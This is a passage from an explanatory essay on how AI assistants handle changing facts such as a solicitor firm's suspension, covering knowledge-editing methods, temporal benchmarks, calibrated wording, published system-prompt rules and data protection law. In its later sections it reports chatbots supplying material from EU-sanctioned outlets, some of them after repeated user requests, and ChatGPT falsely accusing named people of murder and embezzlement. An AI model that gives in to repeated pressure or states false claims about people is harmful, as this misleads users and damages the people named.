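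The correction, v − Wk, is the difference between the value the developer wants and the one the store now returns. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C records which directions ordinary keys use most. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns columns into rows. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, called a rank-one matrix.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For any other key x, the output moves by:

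(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the firm's own key. Including C⁻¹ minimises the total disturbance to the sampled keys, but some of them can still have a nonzero fraction. A firm with a very similar name probably has a similar key. If its fraction were 0.5, half of the correction would also apply to that firm.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and 96.4 per cent of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the true answer, the model preferred it 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. They presented ROME as a research tool rather than a practical way to update models, and warned against treating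 language models as authoritative sources of fact in critical settings.

ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Editing the Space Needle's stored location does not change the model's answer when it is asked which landmark Seattle is known for. This is a serious limitation for status facts. When Romain asked about solicitors in Maidenhead, he did not name the closed firm that Claude suggested. An edit attached to the firm's name would do little to stop a model from suggesting the firm.

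### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give a general form of its aim, which is to find the change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

a‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + b‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those the model should keep. The double bars denote the size of the error, and a and b set the balance between learning and preserving. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors for both new and preserved facts so that more facts can be stored.

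AlphaEdit prioritizes preserving what the model already stores. It allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK₀ is zero or nearly zero, so the layer's output for the preserved keys K₀ stays the same or nearly the same. This protects only the knowledge that the sample of keys represents, and a small law firm is unlikely to appear in a sample of general text.

### What stricter tests found

Researchers usually judge an edit in four ways. Success means that the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, and paraphrase means that it still does so when someone words the question differently. Locality means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability means that the model also gets the consequences right. For example, a model that has learned of Harlow and Pike's suspension should also tell a house buyer to find another solicitor.

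Early papers reported success rates near 100 per cent, but the tests were lenient. Many gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer each time it predicted the next one, so one mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let models write freely and had another model grade the result. On questions that Llama-2-7B had previously got wrong, six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work.

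Two methods that store edits in added components pulled this average down, while ROME scored 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent. Much of the drop came from what the models wrote after the right answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". An edited assistant could likewise write "suspended" and then add something false about the firm.

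These figures are for a single edit to a previously unedited model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success across methods and models fell to 9.3 per cent. ROME and MEMIT reached at most 0.2 per cent. A fine-tuning method did best, at 40.5 per cent, but models edited with it answered at most about a fifth of unrelated questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues traced this collapse to the growth of the weights. If each edit ignores earlier ones, the size of the edited matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Protecting earlier edits makes the growth logarithmic, but in their tests AlphaEdit with this protection still failed by 2,000 edits. After every edit, their own method computes the matrix that would have resulted from making all the edits so far at once, which keeps the growth below a fixed limit.

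After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the method still had a success rate of 91.3 per cent, and the model scored 70.5 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits. But the model gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of reworded questions, and locality, which measures how well edits leave unrelated answers unchanged, was 8.8 per cent. On another dataset, the score on reworded questions was 84.5 per cent and locality was 37.2 per cent. Users rarely word a question exactly as the developer did, so the score on reworded questions is a better guide than the success rate to what they would experience.

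Other recent methods also survive long sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions in the weights that general abilities depend on most, and report gains in runs of up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines two editors that reached 20,000 edits by normalising their updates, and finds that they collapse immediately without this step. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, change only a sparse set of components and kept general test scores intact after 3,000 edits. Collapse is therefore no longer inevitable, but a model that survives 20,000 edits may not apply each one correctly.

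### Editing compared with putting the fact in the input

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared editors with SCR, a system that stores new facts as text and adds relevant ones to the model's input. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering, after a sequence of edits:

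| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The unedited model scored only 15.5 per cent for locality, so this column probably counts correct answers to unrelated questions rather than answers that stayed the same after editing. If so, the model lost about half of its few correct answers when edited with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit did much better on a mathematical test of side effects, where the model's accuracy hardly changed after 100 edits.

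The reasoning itself caused some of the errors. An edited model could start with the right word and then reason its way back to the old fact, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two. AlphaEdit averaged 35.5 per cent over the four measures on an ordinary model of similar size and 24.2 per cent on the reasoning model. The second figure is more relevant to the many current assistants that reason before they answer.

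SCR had an easier task than a web search because its store held the new facts and no competing old pages. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) sets out the editors' objections to retrieval: it depends on finding the right text, takes up limited space in the input, and makes the system slower and more complex. Ren and colleagues confirmed the slowdown, finding that SCR adds a delay to every question, while an edited model answers as fast as the original.

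### Keeping the old answer for old dates

An edit that replaces "active" with "suspended" should not change the model's answer on whether Harlow and Pike was authorised in 2024. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, built from 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as successive heads of government. After being edited with ROME, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J correctly answered 99.99 per cent of dated questions about the new fact but only 2.41 per cent of those about the old one.

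Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, offer an explanation. Let k₁ be the key for the firm's name in a question about 2024 and k₂ its key in a question about 2026. For any change Δ to the matrix:

‖Δk₁ − Δk₂‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖

If the keys are almost the same, the edit has almost the same effect on both questions. In Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the activations for a name had a similarity of at least 0.97 out of 1 across the edited layers, whichever date the question gave. Because the keys are only nearly identical, a large enough change could still separate the dates, though it would disturb other facts more. Huang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that no edit at this point can do so. Niwa and colleagues also found that a year alters the activations for a name, so small differences may matter.

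PRISM Edit therefore looks for one value that works for both dates. Its optimiser rewards the model for giving the old answer when the question has an old date, and the new answer when it has a new date or none. Later layers, which do receive the date, then select between them. Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 records from TimeConflict, their benchmark of 22,708 changes in 24 kinds of fact. These are the results for real changes:

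| Method | New fact, dated question | New fact, no date | Old fact, dated question | Both dated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 9.2% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 14.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 34.1% | 49.6% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit nearly doubled AlphaEdit's score for getting both answers right, but it still failed on more than 60% of records. ROME's scores of zero were due to the long sequence of edits as well as the difficulty with dates.

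Harlow and Pike's history would be harder than anything in TimeConflict. The main experiments distinguish between years, but the firm was suspended and reinstated within 2026. The experiments also involve one old answer and one new one, while the firm has had three periods of status. A method that passed every question in the test might still fail to record that the firm was active in February, suspended in April and active again in July.

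Two alternatives don't change the weights. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies components that help a model recall facts for particular years, and alters their activations while the model runs. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) keeps dated changes in an external graph, so that a new fact never overwrites an old one. The graph is similar to the store of dated records described earlier.

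### Editing measured against a register

The volume of changes rules out editing for some registers but not others. Companies House's figures come to about 2,160 dissolutions a day, so a run of 20,000 edits would cover nine days. Computing time is a lesser obstacle, since a day's dissolutions would take a little over three hours at the 5.4 seconds per edit that Huang and colleagues measured. The SRA publishes only about 660 disciplinary decisions a year, so the newer methods could handle decades of them if the number of edits were the only concern. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of over 500,000 question-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata, built because earlier tests were too small or artificial.

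Reinstatement is a problem even at that pace. Suppose that a developer adds the suspension and then the reinstatement to the MEMIT objective. Both have the same key k, with value v₁ for "suspended" and v₂ for "active". Leaving the preserved facts aside, the output that minimises

‖W′k − v₁‖² + ‖W′k − v₂‖²

is (v₁ + v₂)/2, halfway between the two, because the formula contains nothing about which came later. This halfway value need not correspond to either status. Liu and colleagues' method reproduces the joint solution after every edit, so it would have the same fault unless the developer first removed the suspension from its running totals. Protecting earlier edits, which prevents collapse, here means protecting an obsolete status.

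Several facts about a firm can also change, such as its address and its conditions, and they all share the key for its name. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) focuses on edits to facts about the same subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, its method's overall score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

Absence from a register is also hard to edit into a model. A developer can write "not authorised" for one named firm, but the same answer applies to every name missing from a complete register, including names that fraudsters have not yet invented, so no list of edits can cover them all.

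An edit also leaves little to examine when someone investigates a wrong answer. Unlike a new row in a database, it changes many weights by small amounts. A developer can keep a log and a copy of the weight changes, but neither shows how the model will answer an untested question. The edit also applies to only one model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that such changes must be regenerated from explicit records for each new generation of models, so the records have to remain authoritative. A developer who edits statuses into a model therefore still needs the database.

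The developer must also know which facts to edit. Yin and colleagues had to query GPT-J about each fact in a chain to find the latest one it had stored before they could start. MuLan found that models treat changeable facts differently, but this does not identify which of those facts have changed. If the model has already stored the new value, adding a date to the question may be enough. Comparing the model's answers with the register would find the stale ones, but an assistant that can make that comparison can already answer from the register.

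### Where editing could still help

An assistant on a device without a connection can carry a copy of a register that it cannot consult live. Editing may therefore be unnecessary even offline, where the case for it is most obvious. At about 100 bytes per entry, the status of all 5.5 million UK companies would take up roughly 550 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. The copy would go out of date as fast as the edits, but it would at least show its date.

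Editing adds no delay, so it could also save time on facts that users ask about constantly. But if there are only a few dozen such facts, a developer can put them all in every prompt instead. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) includes an editor that does this, and adds retrieval for when the facts no longer fit. Editing then has an advantage only in systems where even a slightly longer prompt is unacceptable.

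Editing a model is best suited to correcting a harmful false claim that it keeps repeating from memory, such as that a particular solicitor has been struck off. A single correction avoids the problems of making many edits, and the harm may justify hours of testing. But in the stricter tests by Yang and colleagues, single ROME edits corrected only 55 to 69 per cent of errors, depending on the model, so a developer would still need a separate check on the output.

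Such an edit can also create new errors. ROME computes its key from a name, so two people called Ashley MacIsaac would share one, and clearing the musician could also clear a namesake who really had a conviction. If the developer changes "struck off" to "practising", the new status can also go out of date. An instruction to check the roll would be a safer replacement, though none of these studies tested one. If the false claim came from a web page that the system retrieved, as may have happened to MacIsaac, editing the weights would not reliably remove it.

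Continued training is better suited to knowledge that lasts, such as which authority licenses conveyancers, what "suspended" means or that OFSI's list has closed. A model that has learned these things can choose the right register and read the entry correctly, and the developer does not have to retrain it each time a firm's status changes.

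## Wording the answer

The user sees only a few sentences about a status, whether it comes from the register, a news page or the model's weights. An assistant can find the right entry and still mislead a house buyer by leaving out a date. It can also help when it finds very little, as long as the user can tell what the answer is based on.

### What the answer contains

A good status answer gives the status, its scope, the authority responsible for it, the source and the as-of date, meaning the date to which the answer applies. If the user is about to spend money or refuse someone a job, the answer also explains how to confirm the status. For a casual question, a link for checking it is enough.

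Answers easily confuse three dates. For Harlow and Pike, an assistant that consulted the live register on 1 December 2026 would have these:

| Date | Harlow and Pike | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| When the status began | 1 June 2026 | Shows how long the firm has been authorised since its suspension |
| When the assistant saw the source | 1 December 2026 | Shows how fresh the evidence is |
| When the model's training data end | January 2026 | None here, because the answer came from the register |

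A reader of "As of January 2026, Harlow and Pike is authorised" might think that the SRA authorised the firm in January, or that someone checked the register then. "Authorised since 1 June 2026, according to the SRA's register today" makes clear both when the authorisation began and when someone checked the register.

The as-of date depends on the source. For a live register, it is the day of the lookup. For a news page, it is the date of the report, even if the assistant fetched the page a minute ago. For the model's memory, the assistant can give only a latest possible date.

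People who write about sanctions professionally already use this form. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that at least 17 Russian media entities were under EU sanctions as of March 2026. A reader in December knows who imposed the sanctions and how old the figure is, and can look for a newer one.

### Four answers about Harlow and Pike

Suppose that a house buyer asks on 1 December whether Harlow and Pike may act for them. The right wording depends on what the assistant has:

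| Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|
| Memory alone | "I haven't checked the SRA's register. My training data, which end in January 2026, describe the firm as authorised, but that may have changed. Please look the firm up on the register before you pay anything." |
| News page of 1 April | "I can't confirm that it may. The SRA suspended the firm on 3 March 2026, according to a news report of 1 April. The suspension may have ended since then, and the SRA's register will show whether it has." |
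| Live register | "Yes. The SRA authorises Harlow and Pike to provide legal services in England and Wales. I checked its register today. The firm was suspended from 3 March to 1 June 2026. Before sending money, call the firm on the number in the register." |
| Register unreachable, nothing else found | "I don't know. I couldn't reach the SRA's register just now. That is a technical fault and no sign of a problem with the firm. You can try the register later or phone the SRA." |

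Only the register supports a "yes". The answer from memory also suggests "yes", which happens to be correct in December, but it doesn't state the firm's status that month. The same words would have been accurate if the buyer had asked in April, when the firm was suspended.

The answer based on the news page gives the date of the suspension. "The SRA suspended the firm on 3 March" remains true after the firm's reinstatement on 1 June, but "the firm is suspended" does not. A reader could assume from the first wording that the firm is still suspended, so the answer has to add that the suspension may be over.

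When a lookup fails, the assistant may mistake the missing result for a missing licence. "I could not find a licence for this firm" would be literally true after a network error, but most readers would take it as a warning. If the assistant found the April page but could not reach the register, it should give the second answer and say that the lookup failed.

### Confidence that falls with age

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. Its confidence in a fact that never changes should stay the same until new evidence arrives, but its confidence in a status should fall as the evidence ages, and fall faster if that kind of status changes often.

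Take the April news page. At the invented rates used earlier, active firms lose their status at λ = 0.02 a year and suspended firms regain it at μ = 1. The chance that a firm is still suspended t years after a report of its suspension is:

1 − (μ/(λ+μ))(1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))

On 1 September, 153 days after the report, t is 0.419 and (λ+μ)t is 0.428. The exponential term is then 0.652, so the chance is 1 − 0.980 × 0.348, or 66 per cent. A developer can decide in advance which words go with which numbers, so that the same number always gets the same words:

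| Date of question | Chance the firm is still suspended | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 96% | "almost certainly still suspended" |
| 20 May | 87% | "very likely still suspended" |
| 1 September | 66% | "probably still suspended" |
| 1 December | 52% | "may or may not still be suspended" |

An assistant that read the page in April and still wrote "almost certainly" in December would be badly overconfident, even though its evidence had not changed.

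The September wording would be wrong about Harlow and Pike, which had been back in business for three months. It would still be calibrated, because about two thirds of firms in that position would be suspended. Calibration does not help the other third, so the answer also needs the date of the report and a way to check the firm's current status.

The same calculation shows that remembering Harlow and Pike's authorisation adds less than one percentage point to an assistant's confidence that the firm is active. If the assistant remembers that the firm was active at the end of January, the chance that it is active on 1 December is 98.9 per cent. But at these rates 98.0 per cent of such firms are active at any time, so an assistant that had never heard of the firm could be almost as confident.

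"Almost certainly authorised" would therefore be calibrated but poor advice, because a £1 lookup is still worth making. Careful wording is for when the assistant cannot check the status, or when the user wants to know how far to trust an old source.

### How readers react to hedges and refusals

Even a well-chosen hedge helps only if it changes what readers do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still relied on some. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

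For status answers, this favours a statement about the particular answer, such as "I haven't checked the register", over "registration details may change", which would be true of any firm. But the participants were answering medical questions in an experiment, and a buyer under pressure to complete a purchase may skim past either phrase.

A long explanation can undo the effect of a hedge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without being more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. If an answer based on memory includes a firm's history, offices and specialisms, the extra detail may therefore make the claim that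 the firm is authorised more convincing without being evidence for it.

Sometimes a model should decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing, because most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. One declined 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The other declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. Declining more often lowered accuracy by two percentage points and removed about two thirds of the errors.

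Users lose less when an assistant declines to give a status fact than when it declines to give most other facts, because it can tell them where to find the answer. "I don't know, but the SRA's register will show it" gives a house buyer nearly everything they need. A refusal that doesn't mention the register is less useful.

### Whether a cutoff disclaimer helps

Many assistants add a sentence about the end of their training data to answers about current facts. There is a simple argument that a disclaimer on every answer is worthless. Let D be the disclaimer. By Bayes' rule, after reading it, a user should put the odds that the answer is wrong at:

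odds before reading D × P(D | answer wrong) / P(D | answer right)

If the assistant always adds the disclaimer, the disclaimer appears with probability 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of error. If the assistant instead warned on 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, and one answer in ten was wrong, an answer with a warning would have a 31 per cent chance of being wrong, and an answer without one would have a chance of under 3 per cent.

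The usual reply is that a model cannot be this selective, because it cannot precisely date what it remembers. Tests have found that, for some kinds of fact, a model's knowledge ended years before its stated cutoff, and GPT-5 often denied knowing facts that it then got right. If warnings depended on the model's assessment of its own knowledge, many stale answers would lack one, and readers would take that as reassurance. On this view, a blanket disclaimer is crude but never falsely reassures readers.

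The model's self-assessment is a bad trigger for a warning, but there are better ones. Software can detect whether the model has just consulted a register, and a developer knows that suspensions end sooner than authorisations do. The software can show "I haven't checked the register" only when that is true, which makes the warning informative without anyone having to work out how old the model's information is. A blanket disclaimer also has some value, because it corrects users who believed that the assistant looked everything up, but they learn this the first time they read it and nothing more by the tenth.

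### What developers instruct

Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of a conversation. The Claude Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. For current facts, such as who holds an office, the prompt tells Claude to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated and point to web search. Claude should mention the cutoff only when relevant, so it should not add a disclaimer to every answer.

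Claude should also neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff that it cannot verify without a search. For example, if a user writes "I heard that the SRA suspended this firm" and the suspension happened after the cutoff, Claude might otherwise wrongly correct the user.

These instructions, applied to licences, lead to the answer from memory about Harlow and Pike. The same prompt has a stricter rule for children's over-the-counter medicines, because a small error can cause real harm and the product's label is the most reliable source. If Claude cannot find the label, it should not give a dose from memory, and should direct the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

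Licences resemble medicines in both respects when a user is about to send a deposit, and a model's memory that a firm is "authorised" adds almost nothing to the base rate. A developer could therefore reasonably extend the medicine rule to such cases, so that the assistant doesn't answer yes or no from memory and names the authority and its register. The looser rule is fine for a student asking whether a famous bank has a licence.

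The prompt also includes a status that changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. These events came after Opus 5's training data, so the prompt includes their dates, the authority and a link to Anthropic's statement. It also notes that Claude knows of them only from this notice, and instructs Claude to look for newer information if it can search. A model that had read only about the suspension would be in the same position as an assistant with the April news page.

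Other statuses in the prompt are less protected against going out of date. The prompt describes an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "not currently available to the public", without dating the statement. The 30 October version listed Fable 5.1 among the most recent public models, and the version ten days later listed Fable 5.2. A status in a prompt goes out of date like any other unless someone keeps revising it.

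The September prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) adds a rule that Claude should admit when it cannot verify an identifier, name or fact it gives, and should not guess when it has no real basis for one. A model that followed this rule would not make up a medical licence number, at least outside a story.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions of these instructions apply only to some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions for chats with search on. An unofficial copy of two earlier prompts, posted as Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, includes an instruction to search before answering any question about a present-day fact, such as whether a law still applies. If the copy is genuine, that instruction is the better rule for licences, though a web search may still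 return an old page instead of the register.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

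An older edition, from February 2025, was more specific about uncertainty. It ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. For Harlow and Pike in April, "authorised, but this may be outdated" is a hedged wrong answer, so by this ranking the assistant should have given no status.

A specification also does not prove that a model behaves as specified. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

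### When to volunteer a status

Most people who need to know a status never ask for it. In the Blind Justice UK test, users who wanted a good solicitor got recommendations without the regulator's decisions. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders found something similar with news when it asked chatbots in June and August 2026 for content from RT and Sputnik, Russian state outlets that the EU sanctioned in March 2022.

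ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied material from outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider. They summarised articles and gave links and verbatim excerpts "without consistently mentioning" the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but supplied the material after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. RSF says this refusal proves that chatbots can comply with the sanctions, and wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and take action over the other chatbots.

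The test combines two complaints. The first, that the chatbots supplied the material at all, is about what sanctions law forbids. The second, that they did not always mention the sanctions, is about a fault in the wording of the answer. The word "consistently" implies that they sometimes did, but The Insider gives no figure for how often. Someone who asks for an RT article by name has chosen the source and may well know what RT is.

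A reader has less protection when the chatbot chooses the source. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost one fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. Questions slanted in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such sources. Because the questions didn't ask for a particular outlet, the case for stating a source's status unprompted is much stronger.

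An assistant can volunteer a status only if it recognises whom the status applies to. Some of the chatbots struggled to identify state-affiliated material when other outlets or websites republished it. A rule that labelled links to RT's own site would miss those copies.

The label should also include the authority behind it and its scope. "Sanctioned" on its own could suggest that every article is false, or that reading one is illegal everywhere. "An outlet under EU sanctions since March 2022" is accurate and lets a reader in Brazil decide how much the sanctions matter, but the assistant has to keep checking that they are still in force.

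In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, one approved reply to a general question about the armed group ISIS adds that it is a designated terrorist organisation. Another names the United States, the United Nations and the European Union as having designated it. Neither gives a date. A similar sentence about Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham would have gone out of date on 8 July 2025, when the US State Department revoked that group's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation. OFAC's separate sanctions listing of the group lasted longer, so an accurate answer would also have to name the list.

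In another example, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas. The approved reply lists those "who seem to have the most online presence" and does not mention licences, although Texas requires estate agents to be licensed. The example is meant to show that giving out business contact details does not invade anyone's privacy, so OpenAI may not have been thinking about licences. But a model that learned from it would choose estate agents much as the chatbots chose solicitors in Doncaster.

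Anthropic's constitution, the document in which it sets out how Claude should behave, asks Claude to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this. For a status, the main competing consideration is harm to the person or firm if the statement is mistaken. Let m be the chance that the status has expired or belongs to someone else, B the benefit to the user if it is correct, and H the harm to its subject if it is not. Volunteering it is worthwhile when:

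(1 − m) × B > m × H

On 1 December, m is 0.48 for an assistant that has only the April page. With the earlier costs of £20,000 for a client's lost deposit and £1,500 for a firm's lost fee, the left side is £10,400 and the right side is £720. The assistant should therefore mention the suspension, even though there is about an even chance that it has ended.

A name-only match on a sanctions list gives the opposite result. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, about 500 alerts were false for every real one. An assistant would be justified in telling a landlord about such a match only if B were about 500 times H. It should look for a date of birth first and not mention the match if it finds none.

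The formula does not cover a penalty that has certainly ended. Such a penalty can still matter, as the suspension of Harlow and Pike does to someone choosing a firm six months later, but repeating it for ever would extend the punishment beyond what the regulator decided. A sensible default is to follow the regulator's own publication periods. An assistant could volunteer an SRA rebuke for three years and a disciplinary suspension for ten years after it ends. After that, it could mention them only if the user asks about the firm's history.

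This default would follow the regulator's judgement, which Blind Justice UK thinks is too lenient. It would also hide a non-disciplinary suspension as soon as it ended. A developer who wants to go further than this default should at least give the end date as prominently as the penalty. "Suspended in March 2026 and reinstated on 1 June" is fairer to the firm than mentioning the suspension first and the reinstatement two paragraphs later.

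### What the law adds for claims about people

A statement that a solicitor is suspended or a tenant is under sanctions is personal data, so data protection law applies to it. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay. The UK has kept the same principle, which protects individuals but not limited companies.

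Under the regulation, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. "The SRA suspended her on 3 March 2026" remains accurate as history after her reinstatement, but "she is suspended" does not. A developer who keeps dated records can correct the second sentence by adding an end date to one row. The stricter tests of knowledge editing showed that correcting it in a model's weights is much less certain to work.

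In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and mixed the story with correct details about his family. noyb relied on the accuracy principle and argued that a general notice about possible mistakes does not make false personal data lawful.

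A Georgia state court gave such notices more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which it decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its summary falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken this as fact. ChatGPT carried general warnings about errors, and in the same conversation it had stated that the lawsuit was filed after its knowledge cutoff. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

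A cutoff disclaimer may thus protect a developer in a defamation case even when it does little for the user. But this was one trial court's ruling, and the journalist who read the summary had the real complaint to compare it with. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of a chatbot's answer has no such document, and may never tell the tenant why.

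## Testing a system on status questions

Careful wording cannot make up for frequent errors about status, so a developer also has to measure how often an assistant is right. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. None of the main benchmarks for changing facts uses a register of licences, but their designers have faced most of the problems that a test of status questions has to solve.

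### How dates entered the benchmarks

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) attached a year to each question in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Their benchmark, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank sentences for the years 2010 to 2020, based on nine kinds of fact from Wikidata. For example, the right ending for "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. When an answer had held for less than five years, a model trained on undated news did worse than models trained on a single year's news. Most suspensions last less than five years. Niwa and colleagues were still taking their questions from TempLAMA in November 2026.

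*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) also includes questions whose answers depend on where they are asked. One is about a status fact, namely which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first. The answer is AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in Australia. Zhang and Choi found that retrieval systems given an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia were about 15 percentage points less accurate when the answer had changed since training than when it had not.

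*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) assigned a date to each question and source document. The answers came from about 11 million news articles published from 2007 to 2020, and a system could use only those published up to the end of the quarter of the question's date. Separate scores for recent and older events showed whether a system that learned new facts had forgotten old ones.

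All of these benchmarks have fixed answer keys. RealTimeQA instead drew new questions from each week's news. Its makers stopped updating it because writing questions by hand cost too much, according to *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025). FreshQA has 600 questions written by people, who regularly update the answers.

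### Generating questions from dated records

Kim and colleagues' own benchmark, TDBench, avoids most of the manual work. It starts from a table in which every row has a start date and an end date, like the one for Harlow and Pike. The table's owner specifies which columns determine the answer at any given time. For a licence, these would be the firm's number, the issuing authority and the legal basis. Without the legal basis, a question about Anthropic's supply-chain designation could have two right answers.

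Software then writes database queries using 13 relations between time periods, such as "before" and "during". A language model turns each query into an ordinary question. Running the query gives the answer, so when a row changes, rerunning the query updates the answer key.

Kim and colleagues also checked the start and end dates that models gave in support of their answers. On current facts from Wikipedia, eight models averaged 56.9 per cent for the answer alone but 35.2 per cent when the dates had to be right too. On data about same-sex marriage laws, the average fell from 83.5 to 40.7 per cent. Checking dates would also catch an assistant that calls Harlow and Pike "authorised since February 2019", which gives the right status for December 2026 but misses the suspension.

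Some TDBench questions have no answer because nobody meets the conditions. Even with the relevant rows in its input, GPT-4o identified only 62.4 per cent of these questions as unanswerable, and Mixtral, the weakest model, identified 7.8 per cent. All eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

### Changed facts beside unchanged ones

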